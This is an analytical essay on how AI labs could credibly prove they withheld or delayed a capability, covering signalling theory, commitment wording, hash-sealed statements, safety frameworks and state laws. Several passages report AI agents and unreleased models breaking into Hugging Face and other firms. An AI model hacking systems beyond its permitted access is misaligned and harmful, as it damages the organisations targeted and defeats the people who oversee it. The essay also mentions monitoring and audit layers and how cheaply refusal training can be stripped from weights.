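# Can an AI lab credibly prove that it held back a capability?

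## What a claim of restraint says, and what would prove it

AI labs sometimes announce that they have kept a finished model off the market, put off a launch or a training run, or left a feature out of a product, and they give caution as the reason. In a restraint claim like this, a lab asserts that it could have trained, released or used something and chose not to, or chose to wait. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims because they can't test a product that was never launched, and the lab's reason for not launching it is even harder to verify.

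A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that make up the model. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. The UK government's 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* similarly defines frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for research on later models.

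On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, that staff are arguing over whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and that some question whether to train new ones at all. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned a delay to the pretraining of a recent model.

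This can be read as a warning. Much of the alarm came from employees, some of whom feared that their own executives would put profit before safety, and a publicity department would be unlikely to write that. Some of what the models had done was also public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

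Other readers took the claim as advertising. The next day, 刘 (2026) asked "warning or marketing?" in *模型太强而不敢发布*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and noted that some of the public see such alarms as a familiar kind of self-praise. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Anthropic's safety record as a narrative that reinforces its market position, and they include its limits on military use in that narrative. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group critical of the industry, says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

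Both readings can be right at once, because a model too dangerous to sell would also impress the public shareholders Anthropic now has. The Riemann proof shows that at least one of the unreleased models is powerful, but not why the company hasn't released it. For the reason, outsiders have to rely on the word of anonymous staff and two spokespeople.

### Five kinds of claim

Labs claim restraint over different things, and a checker would have to look in a different place for each.

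- The lab trained a model and did not release it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to offer to the public. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected technology partners got access instead, so that they could strengthen their defences first.
- The lab released a model late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company had an early Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and held it back to avoid setting off a race. Claude came out in March 2023, and NDTV reports that the wait cost Anthropic its market lead.
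- The lab postponed training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- The lab trained a model and did not use it internally. To take an invented case, a company might finish a model and then bar its own researchers from using it to write code for the next one.
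- The lab withheld a feature from a product it had released. A chatbot that can describe photographs, for instance, might have no way to put a name to a stranger's face.

A claim of restraint can change from one kind into another. Nine weeks after the Mythos system card appeared, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), which turned a refusal to release into a late release. A claim can also be imprecise about its scope. In July, OpenAI was reported to have paused its model training. In September, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had paused "parts of its frontier-model development". A competitor's estimate of how much time OpenAI had given up would depend mostly on which description was accurate.

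Withholding a model from customers is easily mistaken for leaving it unused. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. A lab in that position can keep its best model from everyone else and still use it to build the next one faster. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), saw the same problem in the Hugging Face attack. In an op-ed summarised on CSET's *AI governance* page, she argued that oversight has to reach beyond pre-release testing to the systems that companies use themselves.

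### Four things to prove

Each of these claims contains four statements: the capability existed or was within the lab's reach; the lab did not train it, run it for users or use it, depending on the claim; the lab held back out of caution; and it is still holding back.

A lab can hold back a capability only if that capability was within reach. This is the easiest of the four parts of the claim to prove, because a lab can produce something that only a strong model could have made, such as a proof of a famous theorem. It is harder to prove if the lab never ran the training. "Within reach" then means that the lab had the chips, the data, the staff and a workable plan, and people can disagree about whether a plan would have worked.

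A lab that claims it did not train or use something has to prove a negative. It can open its logs for one data centre to show that no forbidden run took place there, but a sceptic will ask about its other data centres, or about chips it rents under another name. This is the completeness problem, the difficulty of showing that a checker has seen all the records, machines or models that exist. Even a large number of clean logs can't fully prove the claim, because a single undisclosed run would disprove it.

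The problem is familiar from arms control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One approach would be to build only AI systems that could not or would not serve that purpose. For this to work, adversaries would have to believe that the systems they know about meet that description, and that there are no highly capable systems they don't know about. Patell and Guest think that confirming the second might take fairly invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres.

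There is less to search in a single lab than in a country, but some claims are harder to check than others. Pretraining a frontier model occupies many chips for a long time, so a checker who can account for most of a company's chips can learn a lot about whether it trained one. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and a copy of the weights is only a file. A lab can therefore support "we did not train it" more easily than "we trained it and nobody here has used it".

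The reason for a delay poses a different problem, because it depends on what the lab would have done if it had been less careful, which no one can observe. The counterfactual delay is the time between the date on which the lab would have acted without the caution it claims and the date it did act. Suppose a company launches in June and announces that it had the model ready in March. If a chip shortage would have delayed the launch until May anyway, caution accounts for only one month of the three-month wait.

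A delay alone reveals little about why a lab held back a model, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a day later Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that officials lifted the order less than three weeks after imposing it. To customers, the suspension would have looked the same if Anthropic had pulled the models out of caution. The motive for OpenAI's pause is less clear. Its own agents had just broken into other firms, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix things, whatever it thought about the pace of AI. The pause alone doesn't show which of these motives it acted on.

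Evidence that a lab was holding back a capability in April does not show that it will keep doing so. Patell and Guest name two ways in which a sincere commitment can decay, both of which apply to companies. In a "type shift", the intentions change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want something else. In a "power shift", the intentions may stay the same while the reward for breaking the commitment grows, until a penalty that once looked heavy no longer deters. The article on AI Now Institute's site concerns an amendment that weakened a core Anthropic safety principle as competition in the industry grew. Patell and Guest also point out that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, so a check on the original model does not cover later versions.

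The claim is true only if all four statements are true. An outsider who is 90% sure of each statement, assuming the earlier ones are true, should therefore be only about 66% sure of the claim.

### Who needs to be convinced

Not everyone cares equally about all four. Rival labs want assurance that they will not be overtaken if they slow down too. Their position resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Axios applied the term to the labs in July 2026, explaining that everyone may be safer if all of them slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks commercial defeat. So a rival cares most about whether the other lab is secretly training or using something, and whether it will still be holding back in six months. The motive matters to a rival mainly because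 it helps predict how long the pause will last. A promise not to *release* a model gives a rival very little assurance if the lab is meanwhile using that model to build its successor.

The public needs honesty about risk. If a company calls a model too dangerous to sell, people outside want to know whether the danger is real, whether staff are using the model anyway, and whether the company held it back for a more mundane reason than caution. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called for more transparency about frontier training and internal deployment, arguing that democratic decisions are impossible when the public and policymakers lack the information to make them.

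Governments need something they can enforce, so a promise with a date, a threshold and a penalty is much more useful to a regulator than a sincere statement of intent. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Foreign governments also pay attention to these claims, and they may not distinguish a company from its country. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the lab behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

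In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that Gottheimer endorsed, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. It appeared on 28 July 2026 and had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their premise was that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow together. One of them, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in.

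### Cheap talk, costly signals and a worked example

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Cheap talk can still be informative, but when speakers gain from being believed, honest and dishonest ones tend to say the same thing. A press release about restraint is close to cheap talk. It may even bring in money, if customers and investors take it to mean that the company has something too powerful to sell.

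A costly signal is an act that persuades because a party without the claimed quality would find it too expensive to imitate. In October 2023 CSET published a brief on such signals in AI and sorted them into four kinds, which translate fairly easily to a lab:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test every model, that will embarrass the lab if it backs out.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a company pays for large testing facilities.
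- Installment costs fall later, for example through continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in a data centre.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time depending on how it behaves. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

In a case study, the CSET researchers classed Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up future revenue to hold the model back. The cost does seem to have been real. But a cost is evidence of restraint only to the extent that a lab without the claimed caution would have refused to pay it, and a company whose chatbot wasn't ready in 2022 would have lost the same revenue.

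Patell and Guest raise a related objection to sunk and installment costs. The sender incurs these whatever it does afterwards, so an aggressive actor has every reason to incur them too and feign restraint until it is strong enough to stop. They are considering a state on the verge of overwhelming power. The argument is somewhat weaker for a company, which will still face courts, customers and regulators next year, unless the company expects automated research to carry it far ahead of everyone else. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that the owner gets back only by keeping its word, though they concede that such arrangements have little precedent and that the sums might have to be enormous.

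Bayes' rule shows how much a given piece of evidence should move an outsider. Put in terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the lab is restrained ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider is 30% confident that a lab is restrained, and that 90% of restrained labs and 60% of unrestrained labs would announce that they are. Out of 100 labs, 27 of the 30 restrained ones and 42 of the 70 unrestrained ones would make the announcement. Only 27 of those 69 announcements are true, so an announcement raises the outsider's confidence to about 39%. If the lab instead passed a check that 90% of restrained labs and only 10% of unrestrained labs would pass, the outsider's confidence would rise to about 79%, because 27 of the 34 labs that pass would be restrained.

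| What the outsider learns | Chance if restrained | Chance if unrestrained | Confidence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab announces restraint | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| The lab announces nothing | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| The lab passes the check | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| The lab fails the check | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Restrained labs are as likely to make the announcement as to pass the check, so the whole difference comes from how often unrestrained labs can do the same. Announcements also tend to lose their value, because confidence in a lab that announces nothing falls to 10%, as the row for silence shows, and this gives every lab a reason to announce something. Once unrestrained labs make announcements as often as restrained ones, an announcement leaves confidence at 30%.

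The completeness problem could raise the share of unrestrained labs that pass above 10%. If half of all unrestrained labs could pass by showing the checker only their clean machines, a pass would raise a sceptic's confidence from 30% to about 44%, hardly more than a press release would. To raise it to 95%, with honest labs still passing nine times in ten, the check would have to catch about 98% of the labs that were not holding back.

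## Writing the commitment so that a breach would show

A check's ability to catch unrestrained labs depends partly on what the labs promised beforehand. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two acts of restraint, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow more time to improve the model's safeguards. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. The delay had already begun when Anthropic announced it, so unless the company had put the November date on record earlier, an outsider can't rule out that it always planned to start in January. The 14-day promise is better evidence because it covers future models, so Anthropic could still break it.

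A delay is better evidence of caution if the lab named the model in advance. Suppose a lab that takes no special caution releases six models a year, and each independently has an even chance of being delayed for ordinary reasons. The chance of at least one delay is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%, so the lab will nearly always have a delay that it can later describe as caution. If it has to name one model in advance, that model will be delayed by chance only half the time. If it has to name three in a row, all three will be delayed by chance one time in eight. Medical researchers register their trials for much the same reason. If they record which outcome they will measure before they treat anyone, they can't later search through twenty outcomes and report the one that looks best.

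A promise made in advance is still of little use if nobody can tell when the lab has broken it. The wording has to settle seven things:

- the trigger, meaning the event or measurement that brings the promise into force;
- the forbidden act;
- the clock, with a start and an end that someone else could time;
- the exceptions;
- who decides whether the trigger has occurred or an exception applies;
- what the lab publishes, and when;
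- what follows a breach.

### Anthropic's 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) pledges that for 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not apply that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future ...". Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic is adopting the wait "as an experiment", so presumably it could end the practice.

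So there is a trigger, a forbidden act and a number of days. All three are looser than they look.

"The frontier" could mean Anthropic's own best model, the best model on sale from any company, or the best model in existence, including those rivals have not released. Anthropic has no way of knowing what the best model in existence is. If the frontier means the best model on sale, a new Claude could outperform everything Anthropic has built and still be exempt from the wait because a competitor had released something better the week before. Anthropic's own best model is the only one of the three that the company can always measure.

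The commitment also needs a measure of capability on which to base the limit. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. A lab could therefore use more reinforcement learning to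 make an existing pretrained model much better at research, and still report exactly the same loss.

An index of finished models would catch that. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one public scale. But its score would arrive later than the loss, which a lab knows as soon as pretraining ends. Someone has to run the benchmarks on the finished model, and researchers could be using it in the meantime. A pledge could use both measures and apply whenever either one improves.

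A threshold also lets a lab avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the wait applied only to models that beat their predecessor by three points, a lab could train four in a row that each gained two points, and end up eight points ahead without ever waiting. To prevent this, the lab should compare each model with the last one that completed the full wait.

The end of training is hard to pin down too. Pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, then by further adjustments that can continue after release, and the lab saves working copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout. Read literally, a commitment to wait after training would let Anthropic use a checkpoint for research the week before training finishes. A lab could also declare training over, spend two weeks on safety tests that it would have run anyway, and count those two weeks as the wait. If its researchers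 would normally have got the model after ten days of testing, the commitment delays them by only four days.

The word "research" is the loosest of all. Amodei describes AI's part in building AI as a spectrum, from chores that Anthropic has given its models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a future model that builds its successor with no human involved. The words "aimed at" make the test depend on purpose. An engineer who asks the new model to repair a data pipeline may be doing maintenance, although the pipeline feeds the next pretraining run. Safety researchers may develop a training method that also makes models more capable. The new model could also write practice problems for its successor to learn from, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as research. Such cases are common because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

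It is safer to forbid everything and list the exceptions. A version of the pledge that an outsider could catch Anthropic breaking might run like this:

1. *Trigger.* The wait applies to any model that scores higher on the Epoch benchmarks, or has a lower loss on a fixed set of test texts, than the best model to have completed a wait.
2. *Forbidden act.* No employee, contractor or automated agent may use the model, its outputs or any copy of it, except as clause 4 allows.
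3. *Clock.* The wait starts when Anthropic records a fingerprint of the final weights with an outside party, and lasts 336 hours. Further training restarts it. Checkpoints that already meet the trigger are off limits from the moment they do.
4. *Exceptions.* Staff may test the model for dangers and may use it to repair a security flaw that is under attack. They log every use.
5. *Who decides.* An outside evaluator with access to the logs settles disputes about the trigger and the exceptions.
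6. *Publication.* Anthropic announces the start of each wait on the day. Within 30 days of the end, a named executive states publicly whether the company kept to it, and the evaluator publishes its own answer.
7. *Breach.* Anthropic discloses any breach within 72 hours, and the model concerned waits a further 60 days.

A company would have reasons to resist some of this. Clause 3 would be a nuisance for engineers who make small corrections after the main training, and Anthropic might reasonably ask for an exception for them. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a lab can pause more easily on its own terms, because it can reduce disruption by defining the pause around its existing teams and work. But outsiders would find that kind of definition harder to apply.

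Publication also has a drawback, since competitors would learn from the notice in clause 6 that Anthropic has just finished its best model yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic faced this trade-off in October, when it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. Under a similar arrangement, evaluators should be able to publish a yes-or-no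 verdict on whether Anthropic kept to a wait, even if the logs behind it are redacted.

Disclosing more before training would make the trigger harder to dispute. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists, among the items a company might share, the capability level it expects the model to reach and whether that level will approach any risk threshold. A lab that had predicted a record score in writing would have trouble arguing, once the model was finished, that the wait did not apply.

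Anthropic could tighten the wording soon. Its October roadmap schedules a policy on the pace of development, due by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### Fourteen days or ninety

For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. During the wait, nobody could use the model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Compliance would then depend on what the model did, which is easier to check than what the researchers were aiming at. But the wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and "significantly" brings back the problem of small steps.

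Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The assessments would date both events, and the clock can't be run without those dates.

A longer period is also easier to police because a dispute over its starting date puts a smaller share of it in doubt. If Anthropic and a critic disagree by ten days about when training ended, those ten days are 71% of a 14-day wait but 11% of a 90-day one.

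Häggström objects that 14 days is far too little. He supposes that, once AI starts improving itself in earnest, Anthropic could no longer stop it after six more generations of Claude. Even if nothing progressed during the waits, Anthropic would have gained only 6 × 14 = 84 days before what he expects to be a catastrophe, and he thinks six generations may well be an overestimate. He also finds it telling that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt them alone. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its rivals do.

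By the same calculation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of 360 to 540 days, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that nothing progresses in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, note that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind, so the delays they model last weeks or a few months. Häggström is right that 14 days gains little time. Lifland, who also wants a longer wait, still sees some value in practising the technique, and Amodei says that Anthropic may add days later. A record of 14-day waits checked by outsiders would help a lab that one day wants others to believe a 90-day promise, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could build such a record under the November wording.

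### Sealing a statement with a hash

A lab would need to put some commercially sensitive information on record, such as the planned start of a training run. It can fix the text now and reveal it later by publishing a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the secret document. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common one). The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

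The procedure has five steps:

1. The lab writes its statement, for instance "We will begin pretraining our next model on 9 November."
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, and joins it to the statement.
3. It computes h = H(salt + statement), where H is the hash function and the plus sign means placing one after the other.
4. It publishes h somewhere that will give it a reliable date and that the lab can't edit later.
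5. When secrecy no longer matters, it publishes the salt and the statement. Anyone can then run H on them and see whether the result matches h.

The salt is needed because short statements are easy to guess. A rival who suspected the form of the sentence could hash it with each of the year's 365 dates and see which one matched. With a random 256-bit salt, the rival would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

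A match proves that the text existed by the date h appeared and that nobody has altered it since. If Anthropic had published such a hash in the summer, it could now reveal the text and show that November was the plan of record. That would not show that the plan was realistic or that anyone at the company believed in it, because a company can also hash a false statement.

A match also doesn't prove that there was only one statement. A lab could write three, giving November, January and March as the start of pretraining, and publish a hash of each. The hashes look like random characters, so nobody can tell that the statements contradict each other. If pretraining begins in January, the lab can reveal the November statement to claim a two-month delay, or the January one to look punctual, and never mention the others. To appear to have predicted ten yes-or-no decisions correctly, a lab needs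 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hashed statements, one for each possible combination of answers, which a computer can produce in well under a second.

A public numbered register solves this problem. Each entry gets the next number, a date, a subject and a deadline for opening it, and the lab agrees that only statements in the register count. The lab must open every entry by its deadline, and observers treat an unopened entry as a broken promise. If the lab had sealed three start dates for the same model, all three would become public. Each new entry can include the hash of the one before it, so that deleting an entry visibly breaks the chain at that point. An outside body should hold a copy of the register.

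Anthropic already keeps something like part of such a register, without the hashes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording, target dates and status of the company's former safety goals. One goal, set on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and took it off the current list on 19 October. Readers can compare what the company intended with what it later reported, though the archive is on Anthropic's own website.

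It makes more sense for a lab to publish its pledge and seal only the dates or scores that rivals could exploit. If it sealed the whole pledge, nobody outside the lab could read it and object to a breach, so the lab would feel no pressure to keep it until it opened the file.

### Frameworks with an exit for competition

The labs' longest-standing promises to hold back are in their safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as models become more dangerous. METR compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. They also include provisions for updating the policy, so a lab can technically comply with its framework by changing it first.

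Anthropic has used that freedom more visibly than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, centered on a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with a conditional one. Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and the roadmap of dated goals.

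Three more revisions took effect between late April and early July. Anthropic posts them with marked-up copies showing each change, along with a policy for staff who want to report noncompliance. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, was still current on 2 December. The 14-day pledge is therefore not in the policy, and Anthropic could abandon it without amending anything.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment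 did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Since September 2025, it has extended its safety reviews beyond public launches to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, so of the three frameworks, this one deals most directly with the subject of Anthropic's waiting period. But it gives the company a broad way out of its commitments. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

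OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a rival's release is public and OpenAI has promised to announce that it is relaxing its rules. Lowering a safeguard for competitive reasons without saying so would be a breach. Anthropic's condition depends on what its leaders believe about their lead, and they could change their minds in private. Irving sees a general weakness in making restraint depend on rivals. The company has promised to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A lab could improve its clause by naming the evidence in advance, such as a competitor's published score above a stated level, and by giving notice before it relaxes anything.

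### What a false statement costs

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. The law requires large frontier developers, defined by training compute and annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, their management of that risk, or their compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk have legal protection. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

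These rules let a lab add legal consequences for breaking its promise. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking the wait would itself be a violation. The pledge is harder to enforce as a line in its chief executive's essay. If Amodei was sincere when he made the promise, it does not become a false statement because Anthropic later breaks it. But a public declaration that the company had kept the wait, when it hadn't, could well be one, which is why clause 6 includes a signed statement.

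SB 53 also covers internal use, but it requires only infrequent reports. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A 14-day wait could begin and end six times between two quarterly summaries. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, so rivals and the public would not see them.

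New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers of the same size to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028. Amodei wants a federal law to leave room for such state rules. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with the federal law should not shield companies from liability for harm.

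The fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that either law covers, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. A fine alone won't deter a company if a two-week head start on the next model is worth more than $1 million. Publicity and the prospect of repeated violations may deter more. Anthropic's public shareholders may also be a stronger deterrent, because US securities law allows investors to sue over materially misleading statements, with damages that can far exceed $1 million.

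The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no such force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. They are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee receive all the reports. They also promised to work to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

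Some of this could help expose a breach, since an auditor inside the company may notice one and the board would hear of it. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and names no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories did not promise to hold anything back, so a lab could honour the whole accord and still use each new model to work on its successor from the day training ended.

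## Showing that the capability exists without releasing it

A lab can keep even a carefully worded promise without giving anything up if it never had anything worth withholding, so it also has to show that the model exists and can do what the lab says it can. The simplest way would be to let everyone try the model, but then the lab would no longer be holding the capability back.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

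OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2, the first well-known language model to be released in stages. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but didn't release it because the company worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It published a paper, test scores, samples and a working model about a twelfth of the size, then released larger versions over the next nine months.

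| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

While the largest versions of GPT-2 were still private, OpenAI shared them with selected research groups, who studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the output was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. The smaller version was public by the autumn, so OpenAI was then withholding very little.

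Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of a known design, and keeping it private brought the company a lot of press while stopping academics from testing its claims. OpenAI had also selected the most widely quoted sample, a news story about unicorns that spoke English, and labelled it as the product of ten tries. In February nobody outside the company could tell how typical it was.

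The later releases gradually reduced that doubt. OpenAI's paper had included scores for all four model sizes, and by August three of them had been released, so anyone could run those three and check their published scores. If the scores were accurate, those for the fourth were easier to believe.

### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence is a benchmark score that a lab reports for its own model. The lab chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat them without access to the model. Inventing a score would be risky, because staff would know about it and a false statement about catastrophic risk can break California law, but the lab could much more safely publish only its most flattering scores.

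A lab can do better by publishing something that only a strong model could have made and that readers can check. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof in the language Lean. A computer can verify every step of a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI to accept the theorem.

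But checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who wrote it. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for both the date and the lack of human help, although a hash published that day would have proved the date. Still, it's hard to believe that people did most of the work, because experts had failed to refute the hypothesis for about 25 years and the labs produced several results of this kind within weeks.

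Readers can sometimes test a published result on new cases. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had developed on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model worked on it for about 60 hours, and Anthropic estimates that the attack cuts the work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. The published material lets readers make and test new HAWK-256 keys, so a sceptic can try the attack on a key that Anthropic has never seen.

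Results like these are very hard to fake, but they demonstrate only a narrow range of capabilities. A model that refutes a famous hypothesis may or may not be able to break into a bank, and a lab can't safely publish a method for breaking into banks as proof.

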